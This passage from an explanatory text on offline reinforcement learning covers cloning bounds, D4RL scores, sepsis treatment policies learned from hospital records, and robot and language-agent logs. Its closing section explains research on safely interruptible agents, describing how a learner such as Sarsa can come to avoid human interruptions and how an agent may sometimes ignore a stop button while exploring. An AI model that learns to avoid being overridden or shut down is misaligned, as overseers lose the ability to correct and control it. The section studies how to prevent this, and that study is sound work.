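A fourth approach adds a cloning term to the training of a separate policy network. Liang, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Matching Q-Learning*, write the policy's loss as −ηQ(s,a_π) − log π(a|s), where a_π is an action the policy proposes and a is the recorded action. The first term favors actions with high Q estimates, and the second favors the recorded action. TD3+BC (2021) adds such a term to the TD3 algorithm.

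### When cloning is enough

All of these methods can be turned most of the way into behaviour cloning, which is simpler and needs no rewards. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare worst-case guarantees for tasks in which the total reward never exceeds 1, such as those where a robot succeeds or fails once. Let S be the number of states, N the number of records and H = 1/(1 − γ) the horizon. C* again measures how well the data cover the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss is at most

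- cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- a pessimistic offline method: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

With perfect expert data, C* is 1 and the first term for cloning disappears. No method can guarantee a smaller loss than the remaining SH/N, because the loss comes from states missing from the data, and the logged rewards give no information about those states.

Small flaws in the data reverse the comparison on long tasks. With 1,000 states, H = 100 and C* = 1.01, ten million records give a bound of 0.51 for cloning and 0.11 for the pessimistic method. A billion records reduce the pessimistic method's bound to 0.01 but cloning's only to 0.50, because a clone copies the demonstrator's mistakes however many examples it sees. These are upper limits, so cloning may do much better in practice. Kumar and colleagues point out that C* can exceed 1 even if the expert is perfect, for example if the robot starts from different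 positions after training.

Value learning can also outperform cloning on expert data if only a few states are critical. When a robot drives across an open floor, for example, many actions are equally good, and mistakes matter only at the doorways. Rewards help a learner find where precision matters, whereas cloning treats every deviation from the expert alike.

In experiments on mazes, robot manipulation and Atari, carefully tuned offline methods beat behavioral cloning on several long tasks when both used the same amount of expert data. Offline methods trained on noisy data could also beat cloning trained on expert data. Noisy data includes mistakes and recoveries, which perfect demonstrations lack.

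### Benchmark scores

Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of simulated robot datasets that Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. For three robots that run, hop or walk, the "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the "medium-replay" data come from its whole training history. The "medium-expert" data mix the partly trained policy's steps with an expert's.

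The table averages scores that Kim and Oh (2026) report in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their own method, CPQL, combines CQL's penalty with multi-step targets.

| Data | Cloning | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random | 2.4 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 30.5 |
| Walking robots, medium | 56.1 | 63.8 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 85.4 |
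| Walking robots, medium-replay | 24.8 | 62.4 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 86.9 |
| Walking robots, medium-expert | 62.7 | 99.6 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 106.5 |
| Walking robots, expert | 102.1 | 104.9 | 100.4 | 104.8 | 108.0 |
| Medium and large mazes | 0.0 | 3.5 | 36.4 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Human demonstrations, robot hand | 9.1 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

On expert data, all five methods score within eight points of one another. Cloning falls far behind on medium-replay and medium-expert data because it copies the weaker behaviour along with the stronger.

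Part of that gap comes from cloning low-return trajectories. A 2021 comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues included a version of cloning that copies only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns. It averaged 74.0 on nine walking datasets, close to 76.9 for IQL and 77.6 for CQL. But on six maze datasets it averaged 22.4, compared with 63.0 for IQL. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or no complete good routes to copy, so the learner has to join pieces of different trajectories.

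Kostrikov and colleagues show the same effect in a small U-shaped maze, using data from one perfect trajectory and 99 random ones. When a method learned the behaviour policy's values and improved on them only once, its values stopped reflecting the goal a short distance away from it. IQL with τ = 0.95 repeated the improvement at every step back from the goal, and its values came close to optimal.

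The human demonstrations come from four tasks for a robot hand: turning a pen, opening a door, hammering and moving a ball. Turning a pen accounts for most of every average, and no method in the table scored above 15 on any of the other three tasks.

Small differences between methods on D4RL mean little. Kim and Oh took many of the older methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. For cloning on the human pen data, they report 34.4, while Kostrikov and colleagues reported 63.9. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that single changes to IQL's implementation, such as a different learning rate or unscaled rewards, lowered its total score by 14% to 17%. CPQL's lead over the next best method on the walking datasets is about 5%. The difference between 0 and 57 in the mazes is far too large to explain this way.

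The 2026 papers also differ on which approach is best. Liang and colleagues describe policy learning with a cloning term as one of the strongest frameworks on D4RL. They extend it with a generative policy that can represent several distinct good actions in the same state. A simple policy might average those actions into a bad one.

### Do the penalties discard good actions?

Even if the back door really were worth 10, BCQ, CQL and IQL would steer the robot away from it. Several recent papers describe attempts to recover good actions like this one.

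Choi and Xu (2026) argue in *RankQ* that CQL in effect keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, whether those were good or bad. This does most harm when the data contain many failures. CQL's estimates for unrecorded actions can also fall without limit, and the learner may need many updates to correct them if it later trains by interacting with the environment. Cal-QL, an earlier modification of CQL, stops lowering an estimate once it reaches the value of a reference policy. Choi and Xu object that it still favours every recorded action over every unrecorded one.

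RankQ adds a ranking to the training objective. For a step from a successful attempt, it ranks the recorded action first, then a slightly altered version, a more strongly altered version and a random action. For a step from a failed attempt, it requires only that the recorded action rank above a random one. The value estimates then rise toward successful actions instead of toward all recorded ones.

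Choi and Xu used RankQ to improve a pretrained robot model that turns images and instructions into movements. After training on 200 recorded attempts per task and practicing further in simulation, the model had an average success rate over three tasks 38.2 percentage points above that of the next best method. In another experiment, training in simulation raised a real robot's success rate at stacking cubes from 43.1% to 88.9%. Both results include practice after the offline phase, so they do not show how well RankQ would work from a log alone. The method also requires a record of which attempts succeeded.

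Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, try to separate promising unrecorded actions from harmful ones during the offline phase. Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models (networks that restore noisy data) on the recorded actions and states. If a model restores an action badly, DOSER treats the action as unfamiliar and predicts the next state with a learned model of the environment. An unfamiliar action counts as beneficial if the predicted state is familiar and worth at least as much as the state the best recorded action leads to. DOSER raises the value estimates of beneficial actions and pushes those of other unfamiliar actions toward the lowest possible value. Wang and colleagues report that it does especially well on data from weak policies.

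This test could go wrong in the hall because it compares next states, while the back door's disadvantage lies in its immediate reward. All three doors lead to the dock, a familiar state where the trip ends. If the model predicts this correctly, DOSER would count the back door as beneficial and move its estimate toward that of the side door, up to a scaling factor. The new estimate would be better than 10 but still well above the true value of 1.

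A more cautious proposal uses the difference between two value networks' estimates as a sign of error. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract half this difference from the average of the two estimates, then shift the policy's actions slightly to raise this cautious estimate. Adding this step improved TD3+BC and a diffusion-based method on D4RL. But if the two estimates for the back door were 14 and 6, the cautious estimate would be 10 − 4 = 6, still above the side door's 5.

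Each of these methods depends on an assumption that the log cannot confirm for actions it does not contain. RankQ assumes that actions close to successful ones are better than distant ones. DOSER assumes that its model predicts untried actions well, and the auxiliary policy assumes that networks' outputs differ where they are wrong. These assumptions may hold for small changes to a robot's movements, but they are harder to justify for a drug that no doctor in the records prescribed.

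### A billion steps of data

In the scaling study by Park and colleagues, the performance of standard methods often levelled off as the data grew from 1 million steps to 1 billion. The tasks, which can take more than 1,000 steps, include using a robot arm to move eight cubes or solve a puzzle by pressing buttons, and making a humanoid walk through a giant maze. The data came from scripts that performed random movements, and the learner had to combine these movements to reach a given goal.

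The standard methods included IQL, cloning and SAC+BC, which adds a cloning term to a common online algorithm. Park and colleagues then tried networks up to 35 times as large. The largest, with 591 million parameters, took eight days to train and helped on some tasks but did not solve the hardest. Changes to the learning rate, batch size, network type and other settings did not help consistently either.

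In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park, the study's first author, argues that the cause is bias in Q-learning's targets. A language model is trained to predict the actual next word, but a Q-learner's target includes its own estimate of the next state's value, which contains the error of the estimate after that.

Suppose each update makes an estimate 0.01 too high relative to its target. Without discounting, the estimate 1,000 steps from the goal is too high by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the error comes from the network and the maximum over actions, more data of the same kind will not remove it, and a network with half the bias would still be off by 5.

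Discounting limits the accumulated error but also shrinks the value of distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, the accumulated error cannot exceed 1, but a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth only 0.00004. With γ = 0.999, the same reward is worth 0.37, but the error is 6.3. In practice, errors partly cancel out, though taking a maximum favours overestimates.

The combination-lock experiment supports this argument. One-step DQN had larger errors than the 64-step version even though it fitted its targets about as well, and larger networks and slower updates made little difference. Park also points out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in Go and in training language models, did not rely on one-step Q-learning, but he calls this evidence anecdotal.

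### Shortening the horizon

With 64-step targets, only about 16 estimates build on one another in a 1,000-step task, and the error of 10 in the example falls to 0.16. When Park and colleagues gave SAC+BC multi-step targets and changed nothing else, its results improved substantially on many of the tasks, including the performance it eventually reached.

The policy can also limit performance. Even with perfect values, a network must learn which small movement is right for a goal hundreds of steps away. In a *hierarchical policy*, one part chooses a nearby subgoal and another chooses the movements to reach it. On the eight-cube task, no method without a hierarchical policy made progress. Hierarchical cloning, which learns no values, also improved on ordinary cloning.

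SHARSA, the method that Park and colleagues propose, shortens both horizons:

1. A cloned policy proposes several subgoals of the kind that the recorded trajectories reached n steps later.
2. A value function, which the learner trains with Sarsa on n-step pieces of the data, picks the best proposal.
3. A second cloned policy chooses the movements toward that subgoal.

The first two steps resemble BCQ, with subgoals in place of actions. SHARSA depends heavily on the behaviour policy because both of its policies imitate the logged data, and it assumes that short stretches of the recorded trajectories are close to optimal. A variant relaxes this assumption by using values to choose movements as well. Only SHARSA and this variant made real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all. More data did not always improve the results.

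### Is the horizon the real obstacle?

Longer tasks often have more reachable states, and the amount of data needed may grow with the number of states, as it does in the bounds for tabular methods. If each cube can be in one of ten places, two cubes have about 100 arrangements and eight have about 100 million. A billion recorded steps would cover each arrangement of eight cubes only about ten times on average, even ignoring the positions of the arm.

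Park and colleagues checked their data by showing that the same collection script was sufficient for tasks with fewer objects. Those tasks also have far fewer states, so the check does not show that the data were sufficient for the harder tasks. The combination lock is better evidence that the horizon is a problem, since it has at most 4,096 states and the data covered all of them. On the robot tasks, shortening the horizon helped even with the same data, so a shortage of data cannot be the only problem. But no method mastered all four tasks, and poor coverage may be part of the reason.

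### Later attempts

CPQL (Kim and Oh, 2026) uses the bias in uncorrected multi-step returns. Peng's Q(λ) learns the values of a mixed policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ, which reduces the influence of unrecorded actions when the dataset is fixed. With λ = 0.5 and the back door still estimated at 10, the hall's value is 0.5 × 2.3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.15 instead of 10. Once CQL's penalty has ruled out the back door, the hall's value is 3.65, which reflects only part of the side door's advantage because the behaviour policy is still mixed in.

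Errors also shrink faster, since each round multiplies them by γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). For γ = 0.99, halving an error takes 69 rounds with one-step targets and 35 with λ = 0.5. In tests on one of the walking robots, CPQL did well over a wide range of penalty strengths, while CQL's scores changed sharply with the penalty strength. Kim and Oh also combined CQL with Retrace, tree backup and plain multi-step targets. These versions learned faster at first, but their performance later dropped.

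Kim and Oh warn that multi-step targets can hurt performance when the recorded behaviour is poor, and that one-step targets may be better in that case. CPQL used at most five recorded steps at a time, and the D4RL results do not show whether it could solve the much longer tasks in Park and colleagues' study.

Multi-step targets and two-level policies shorten the chain of estimates only by a constant factor, as *Q-learning is not yet scalable* acknowledges. *Divide-and-conquer value learning* would shorten it much more. To estimate the distance from a start to a goal, the learner picks a midpoint and adds the estimated distances of the two halves. It splits each half the same way, down to single recorded steps, so a route of 1,024 steps needs ten levels of estimates. If each level overestimates by 1%, the total is about 10% too high, whereas the same error at each of 1,024 one-step updates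 would make the estimate useless.

This works for goal-reaching tasks, where the distances along two parts of a route add up. The learner still has to choose the midpoint by comparing estimated distances, so it favours midpoints whose distances it underestimates. The method therefore needs its own protection against routes that the data do not support.

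## Learning from the records of hospitals, robots and software agents

Researchers have to use old records to estimate the value of a policy for treating critically ill patients, and those records often omit some of the information that guided the doctors. They can test a policy for a robot or software agent by running it, which makes its mistakes much easier to find.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Two of its main treatments in intensive care are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues looked for better doses in the records of past patients.

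The AI Clinician program was developed using 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Each stay was divided into four-hour steps, and the patient was described at each step by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Clustering grouped these descriptions into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions. The only reward came at the end of the record, 100 for survival and −100 for death. The discount factor γ was 0.99.

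To build the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions with fewer than five examples, and calculated the best policy for the resulting model. They did not use Q-learning updates, but Q-learning that replayed the same restricted records forever would reach the same values and so face the same difficulties. They repeated the process with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit on Boston patients they had set aside. Choosing the best of 500 noisy estimates risks maximisation bias, so the test at other hospitals is important.

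In that test, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

Converting these values into death rates shows how large the estimated benefit is. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough formula for stays of T steps and a death rate of m:

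value ≈ γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m)

If a stay lasts 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% recorded at the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 1%, or 8% without discounting. New doses of two existing treatments are unlikely to prevent so many deaths, so a fault in the evaluation is the more likely explanation.

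### Why long treatments leave few matching records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy generated. Komorowski and colleagues used a form of importance sampling, which gives a patient's outcome more weight if the new policy would likely have chosen the treatments the patient received. If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, a patient's weight falls to zero when the doctors chose a different action even once.

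Long stays therefore rarely count. Suppose the doctors choose the new policy's action 70% of the time at every step. The probability that their actions match the policy's throughout a four-step stay is 0.7⁴, or 24%. For a 13-step stay, it is 0.7¹³, or about 1%.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the effect on sepsis records from the same Boston database, using a policy they had learned themselves.

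| Patients in the test data | Number | Average stay in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,855 | 13 |
| Treated throughout as doctors most commonly treat patients in the same state | 167 | 6 |
| Treated throughout as the learned policy recommends | 25 | 3.7 |

The middle row is close to the best case, because a policy without randomness cannot resemble the doctors' practice more closely. An estimate based on 25 unusually short stays is weak evidence about patients who need days of treatment.

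Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. This gave every patient a nonzero weight. But if doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended action or a particular alternative, a step with the recommended action still multiplied the patient's weight by a factor about 2,400 times larger than a step with the alternative.

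*Doubly robust* methods combine importance sampling with a model of outcomes. They give steadier estimates, but the model's errors can affect the result. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their policy with a model alone, some of the estimates were so high that they implied no patients would die and stays would be less than half the usual length.

Newer work has the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes treatments and a learned value function chooses among them. On 500 patients from the Boston database, one version scored higher than the doctors under two evaluation methods. But for a policy that chose treatments at random, one of these methods gave a positive estimate and the other a negative one. The importance-sampling estimate for every policy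 that departed from the doctors' practice effectively relied on few patients.

### The dispute over the sickest patients

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in the original results that a policy of giving neither treatment to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that patients who die despite good treatment lower the doctors' score, but hardly affect the AI Clinician's score if it would have treated them differently. A policy could therefore score well by disagreeing with the doctors on hard cases.

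Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-treatment policy's score came from the patients who received neither treatment, who were the healthiest. They saw no such effect for the AI Clinician, since it recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. Their reply explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the method can overrate a policy by selecting healthier patients. Higher average doses do not rule out this bias, because the AI Clinician could still agree with the doctors mainly in easier cases.

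Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended neither treatment for hours while blood pressure was dangerously low. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different model with different patients, and that a single case proves little. But Gottesman and colleagues had also found in their own experiments that learned policies often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. This is an example of extrapolation error. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment looked better even though the data contained very few examples of it.

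Leaving out rare transitions gives the AI Clinician some protection. In 513 of its 750 states, it recommended an action that doctors had taken more than 5% of the time, but in the other 237, doctors had taken the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is weaker evidence than it seems. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, and found a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that chose at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses in the data, so a big gap mainly identifies patients who received very high doses, and those patients were the sickest.

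Another criticism is that the four-hour steps can hide the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one step. The record may then show a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor, and the program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

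Such choices can change the recommendations greatly. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a clustering of the same data into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports that sepsis treatment policies learned with a neural-network form of Q-learning also change with the input variables, the length of the time step, the reward and the random seed.

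Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is far from ready for use with patients. Three of its developers also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which recommends checking how many patients an evaluation actually depends on. According to the guidelines, learning from records is likely to be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

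### When the log omits what the doctor saw

More matching patients would not help if the log omits a factor that affects both treatment and outcome. Suppose half the patients with a disease have severe cases and half have mild ones. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment helps both groups, but the log does not record severity.

| | Survival, severe cases | Survival, mild cases | Survival in the log | Survival if all patients had this treatment |
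|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 60% | 95% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| Untreated | 40% | 85% | 80.5% | 62.5% |

Nine out of ten treated patients are severe cases, so their survival rate in the log is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5%. Nine out of ten untreated patients are mild cases, so their survival rate is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 85 = 80.5%. Treatment appears to lower survival by 17 percentage points, although giving it to everyone would raise survival by 15 points.

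Q-learning makes the same error because of its update target. Suppose the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the treatment decision is the last one. The target is then the recorded outcome, so the estimates converge to 0.635 for treating and 0.805 for not treating. The greedy policy therefore treats nobody, and only 62.5% of patients would survive under it, compared with 72% under the doctors.

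Bootstrapping carries the error to earlier decisions. If an earlier action always leads to this decision with no reward in between, its target is γ × 0.805, but the best policy would achieve γ × 0.775 and the greedy policy only γ × 0.625.

The methods that protect against rare actions do not help here, because exactly half of the patients received the treatment, so both actions are well covered. Neither more records nor importance sampling would remove the bias, as in the example of the person who looked through the glass door.

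If the log records severity, Q-learning can learn separate values for severe and mild cases, and treatment has the higher value in both. But Gottesman and colleagues (2018) warn that compressing a patient's record can discard a common cause, as could happen when a program sorts 48 variables into 750 states. No statistical test can establish that a log contains every common cause, so researchers have to ask clinicians what guides their decisions.

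A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who receives the treatment. Both groups then have about the same mix of severe and mild cases, so researchers would measure survival rates of about 77.5% and 62.5% even if nobody recorded severity.

### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied the narrower decision of when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock, a dangerous form of sepsis with low blood pressure. These patients usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add vasopressin, but trials have given them little guidance on the timing.

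The study, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, used the records of 14,453 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine. The program learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The researchers checked the resulting rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule's options were to start vasopressin or wait.

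The learning method was fitted Q-iteration, according to *OVISS*, a review by The Bottom Line for intensive-care doctors. This batch form of Q-learning computes the targets for all records, fits a new value function to them and repeats. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each hour of survival, with further points for improvements in blood pressure, organ function and other measurements.

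At the hospitals outside California, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule also tended to start it earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule as when they disagreed (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

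Doctors gave vasopressin at some point to 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended it, but only 14% of these patients received it in the hour the rule recommended. The rule also did better than three simpler ones, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate exceeds a fixed limit.

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that, to explain the result, a hidden cause would need to be associated with both agreement with the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46 each. That is not very strong compared with the example of severe and mild cases, where severity is nine times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and multiplies the risk of death by at least four. The study had no data on the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and either could matter.

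Another check used an outcome that the rule should not affect, namely whether deaths fell in odd- or even-numbered hours. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. This is consistent with no hidden bias, but also with a bias as large as the reported benefit.

The result also depended on the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. With γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The Bottom Line points out that the reward for survival ranks some outcomes strangely. A patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20). The Bottom Line also criticises the learning method for not penalising actions that doctors never took in a given situation.

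In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses later observational work and attributes outcomes mainly to the severity of the shock, not to how many hours pass before vasopressin starts. Severity is also the kind of common cause that is hardest to adjust for completely.

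Two later trials compare early and late vasopressin. Both use fixed norepinephrine thresholds, and neither tests the learned rule.

- The *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* has 2,050 participants and is no longer recruiting. It compares a lower threshold with a higher one, and its registry entry gives the higher threshold as 0.4 µg of norepinephrine or its equivalent per kilogram per minute. The treating doctors may depart from either recommendation.
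- *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* is a double-blind randomised trial for 300 patients. An alert prompts the doctor to start vasopressin at 10 to 20 µg of norepinephrine per minute in one group and at 20 to 35 µg in the other. PlainTrial, a trial directory, names the Cleveland Clinic as its sponsor and gives April 2025 as its start.

If early vasopressin reduces deaths in these trials, that will support the general direction of the learned rule. Testing the rule's hour-by-hour recommendations would take a trial in which some doctors receive them and others do not.

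### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Engineers can test a robot's policy soon after training it, so they seldom have to rely on off-policy evaluation. Google's QT-Opt (2018), an early large-scale example of learning from robot logs, used a form of Q-learning to teach robot arms to pick up objects using camera images. It learned a useful policy from a large log of earlier grasps, then improved that policy with further practice on the robots.

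Newer systems, like RankQ, often begin with a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. *ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, trains such a model for a humanoid robot that erases a whiteboard and puts bread into a toaster. The robot works on its own until a supervisor sees that it is about to fail. An operator with a headset and motion-capture equipment then takes control and finishes the task.

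These recordings are hard to learn from because even skilled operators hesitate or move awkwardly when they take over. ROVE therefore counts this period of adjustment as part of the failure. It normally subtracts 1 point per step, but it subtracts 500 at the step where the operator begins to make real progress.

Suppose the operator takes over at step 100, makes progress from step 120 and finishes at step 170. The return from step 100 is −569, while the return from step 121 is −49. The robot's actions before the takeover therefore get a low value even though the attempt succeeded. Without the penalty, those actions would get credit for a success that was due to the operator.

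ROVE then learns the value of each state with an expectile, much as implicit Q-learning does, so that good recoveries count for more than clumsy ones. Its targets span several steps and use only recorded actions. Unlike implicit Q-learning, though, ROVE applies the expectile to chance outcomes too, so a few lucky attempts can raise a state's value.

Over three rounds of practice and retraining, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. A method that only copied the operators' interventions did worse than the policy the robot had before practice. The value estimates evidently helped separate useful corrections from hesitation. As with RankQ, part of the gain came from new practice.

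### Logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task by writing text and issuing commands. When it fixes a bug, for example, its state is all the text so far, including the results of earlier commands, and its action is the next piece of text. The reward may be 1 if the software passes its tests at the end and 0 otherwise.

Logs of software agents can be much better than hospital records. If a log contains all the text the agent saw, it includes everything that guided the agent's choices, so a hidden feature of the task can't bias the learned values by influencing both the action and the outcome. The agent's owner can also record the exact probability of every choice.

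Q-learning still fits the task poorly. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose each one from tens of thousands. If each token is an action, the log contains only one action for almost every state, but the maximum in the update target is taken over every possible token. An attempt can take thousands of tokens, so errors can accumulate over a long chain of targets. Treating each message or command as one action shortens the chain, but the agent can then no longer list all its possible actions to find the best.

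In 2025, Seohong Park wrote in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that on-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO dominated reinforcement learning for language models. He doubted that current forms of Q-learning would scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

In the simplest on-policy methods, the current model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the text of the better attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt scores 0.75 and each failed one scores −0.25. These scores come from actual results, so they involve neither a maximum over untried actions nor an estimate of the next state's value.

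However, on-policy methods can make little use of old data. Importance sampling could in principle correct for the difference between the old model and the new one, but the probability ratios multiply across the tokens of a long text, just as they do across the decisions in a long hospital stay. If the new model makes each token of a recorded attempt just 1% more likely, the weight of a 1,000-token attempt is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. PPO does reuse data to a limited degree.

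For many language-model tasks this hardly matters, because a computer can restart the task and run many copies at once. Park contrasts this with robotics, where collecting as many samples as language-model training uses would take more than several months and require a person to be always present to reset the robot. Agents that negotiate with customers or manage real accounts are more like robots in this respect. Their owners can't replay a conversation to see how the customer would have responded to a different offer, so a method that could learn reliably from logs would be more useful to them.

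## Human interruptions during learning: theorem and gridworld tests

When people sometimes override a learning agent, the agent may learn to avoid being overridden. Tabular Q-learning does not learn this, because an override changes only the behaviour policy, and the update target does not depend on that policy. This requires the agent to learn from the action it carried out, not the one it had chosen. The drawback is that, for the same reason, the agent also ignores damage that makes its own future actions unreliable.

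### The problem and the definition

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside or 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half of the time, and when it rains, a person shuts down the robot if it is outside and carries it back in. If we ignore the time the robot needs to go out, these interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot does better by staying inside. The designers gave outdoor work the higher reward because it matters more, and they did not intend the interruptions to change that priority.

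Part of the trouble is how the interruption happens. A person who carries the robot indoors changes what follows from the robot's action, so the robot learns about the interruption as it would learn about a locked door. Orseau and Armstrong instead let the button replace the robot's policy for a while, so that the robot drives indoors itself. Its behaviour policy is then

b(a|s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + [1 − θ I(s)] π(a|s)

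Here π is the policy the robot follows when left alone, and π_INT is the interruption policy, such as "drive inside". I(s) is 1 if there is a signal to interrupt in state s and 0 otherwise, though values in between are possible. θ is the probability that the robot obeys the signal. It is a setting of the robot, not a measure of how often people press the button.

Suppose an agent learns for a long time with interruptions, which then stop for good. Its policy π is *safely interruptible* if, from then on, it earns as much as the best possible policy would, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as the learning time grows. This must hold for every choice of I and π_INT, with some schedule for θ that rises to 1. In a summary of the paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says the agent should act as though no one will ever interrupt it again, however often people have before.

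### The theorem for Q-learning

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning with a table is safely interruptible under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rates meet the usual two conditions.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its own policy π becomes greedy.
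- θ approaches 1, but only in the limit.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on the convergence theorem for Q-learning. Interruptions change only the behaviour policy, which does not appear in the expected update target. The estimates therefore converge to Q*, the values for the task without interruptions, and a policy that becomes greedy for Q* is optimal for that task.

Sarsa fails the test because its target uses the next action the agent takes, which sometimes comes from π_INT. Its estimates therefore account for the reward lost to future interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the target's next action from π, whatever the agent does next, and call the modified algorithm Safe-Sarsa.

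The conditions on θ and on infinite visits are in tension. If an operator interrupts the agent on every visit to a state and the agent always obeys, it never learns what the other actions do there, so it must sometimes ignore the button. In one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the exploration rate on the nth visit to a state is 1/√n and θ is 1 − 1/√n. The agent then has a 10% chance of ignoring the button on the 100th visit and a 1% chance on the 10,000th. If the operator always presses the button, the agent makes a random move of its own with probability 1/n on the nth visit, or only about 14 such moves in a million visits.

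Few operators would accept an emergency button that fails one time in ten. The slow schedule is designed for the worst case, though. If people interrupt on only half of the visits to each state, the agent can obey every interruption and still explore.

### Two states in which avoiding interruptions pays

Orseau and Armstrong also give a small example, with γ = 0.5. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and leads back to state 1. In state 2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take action b.

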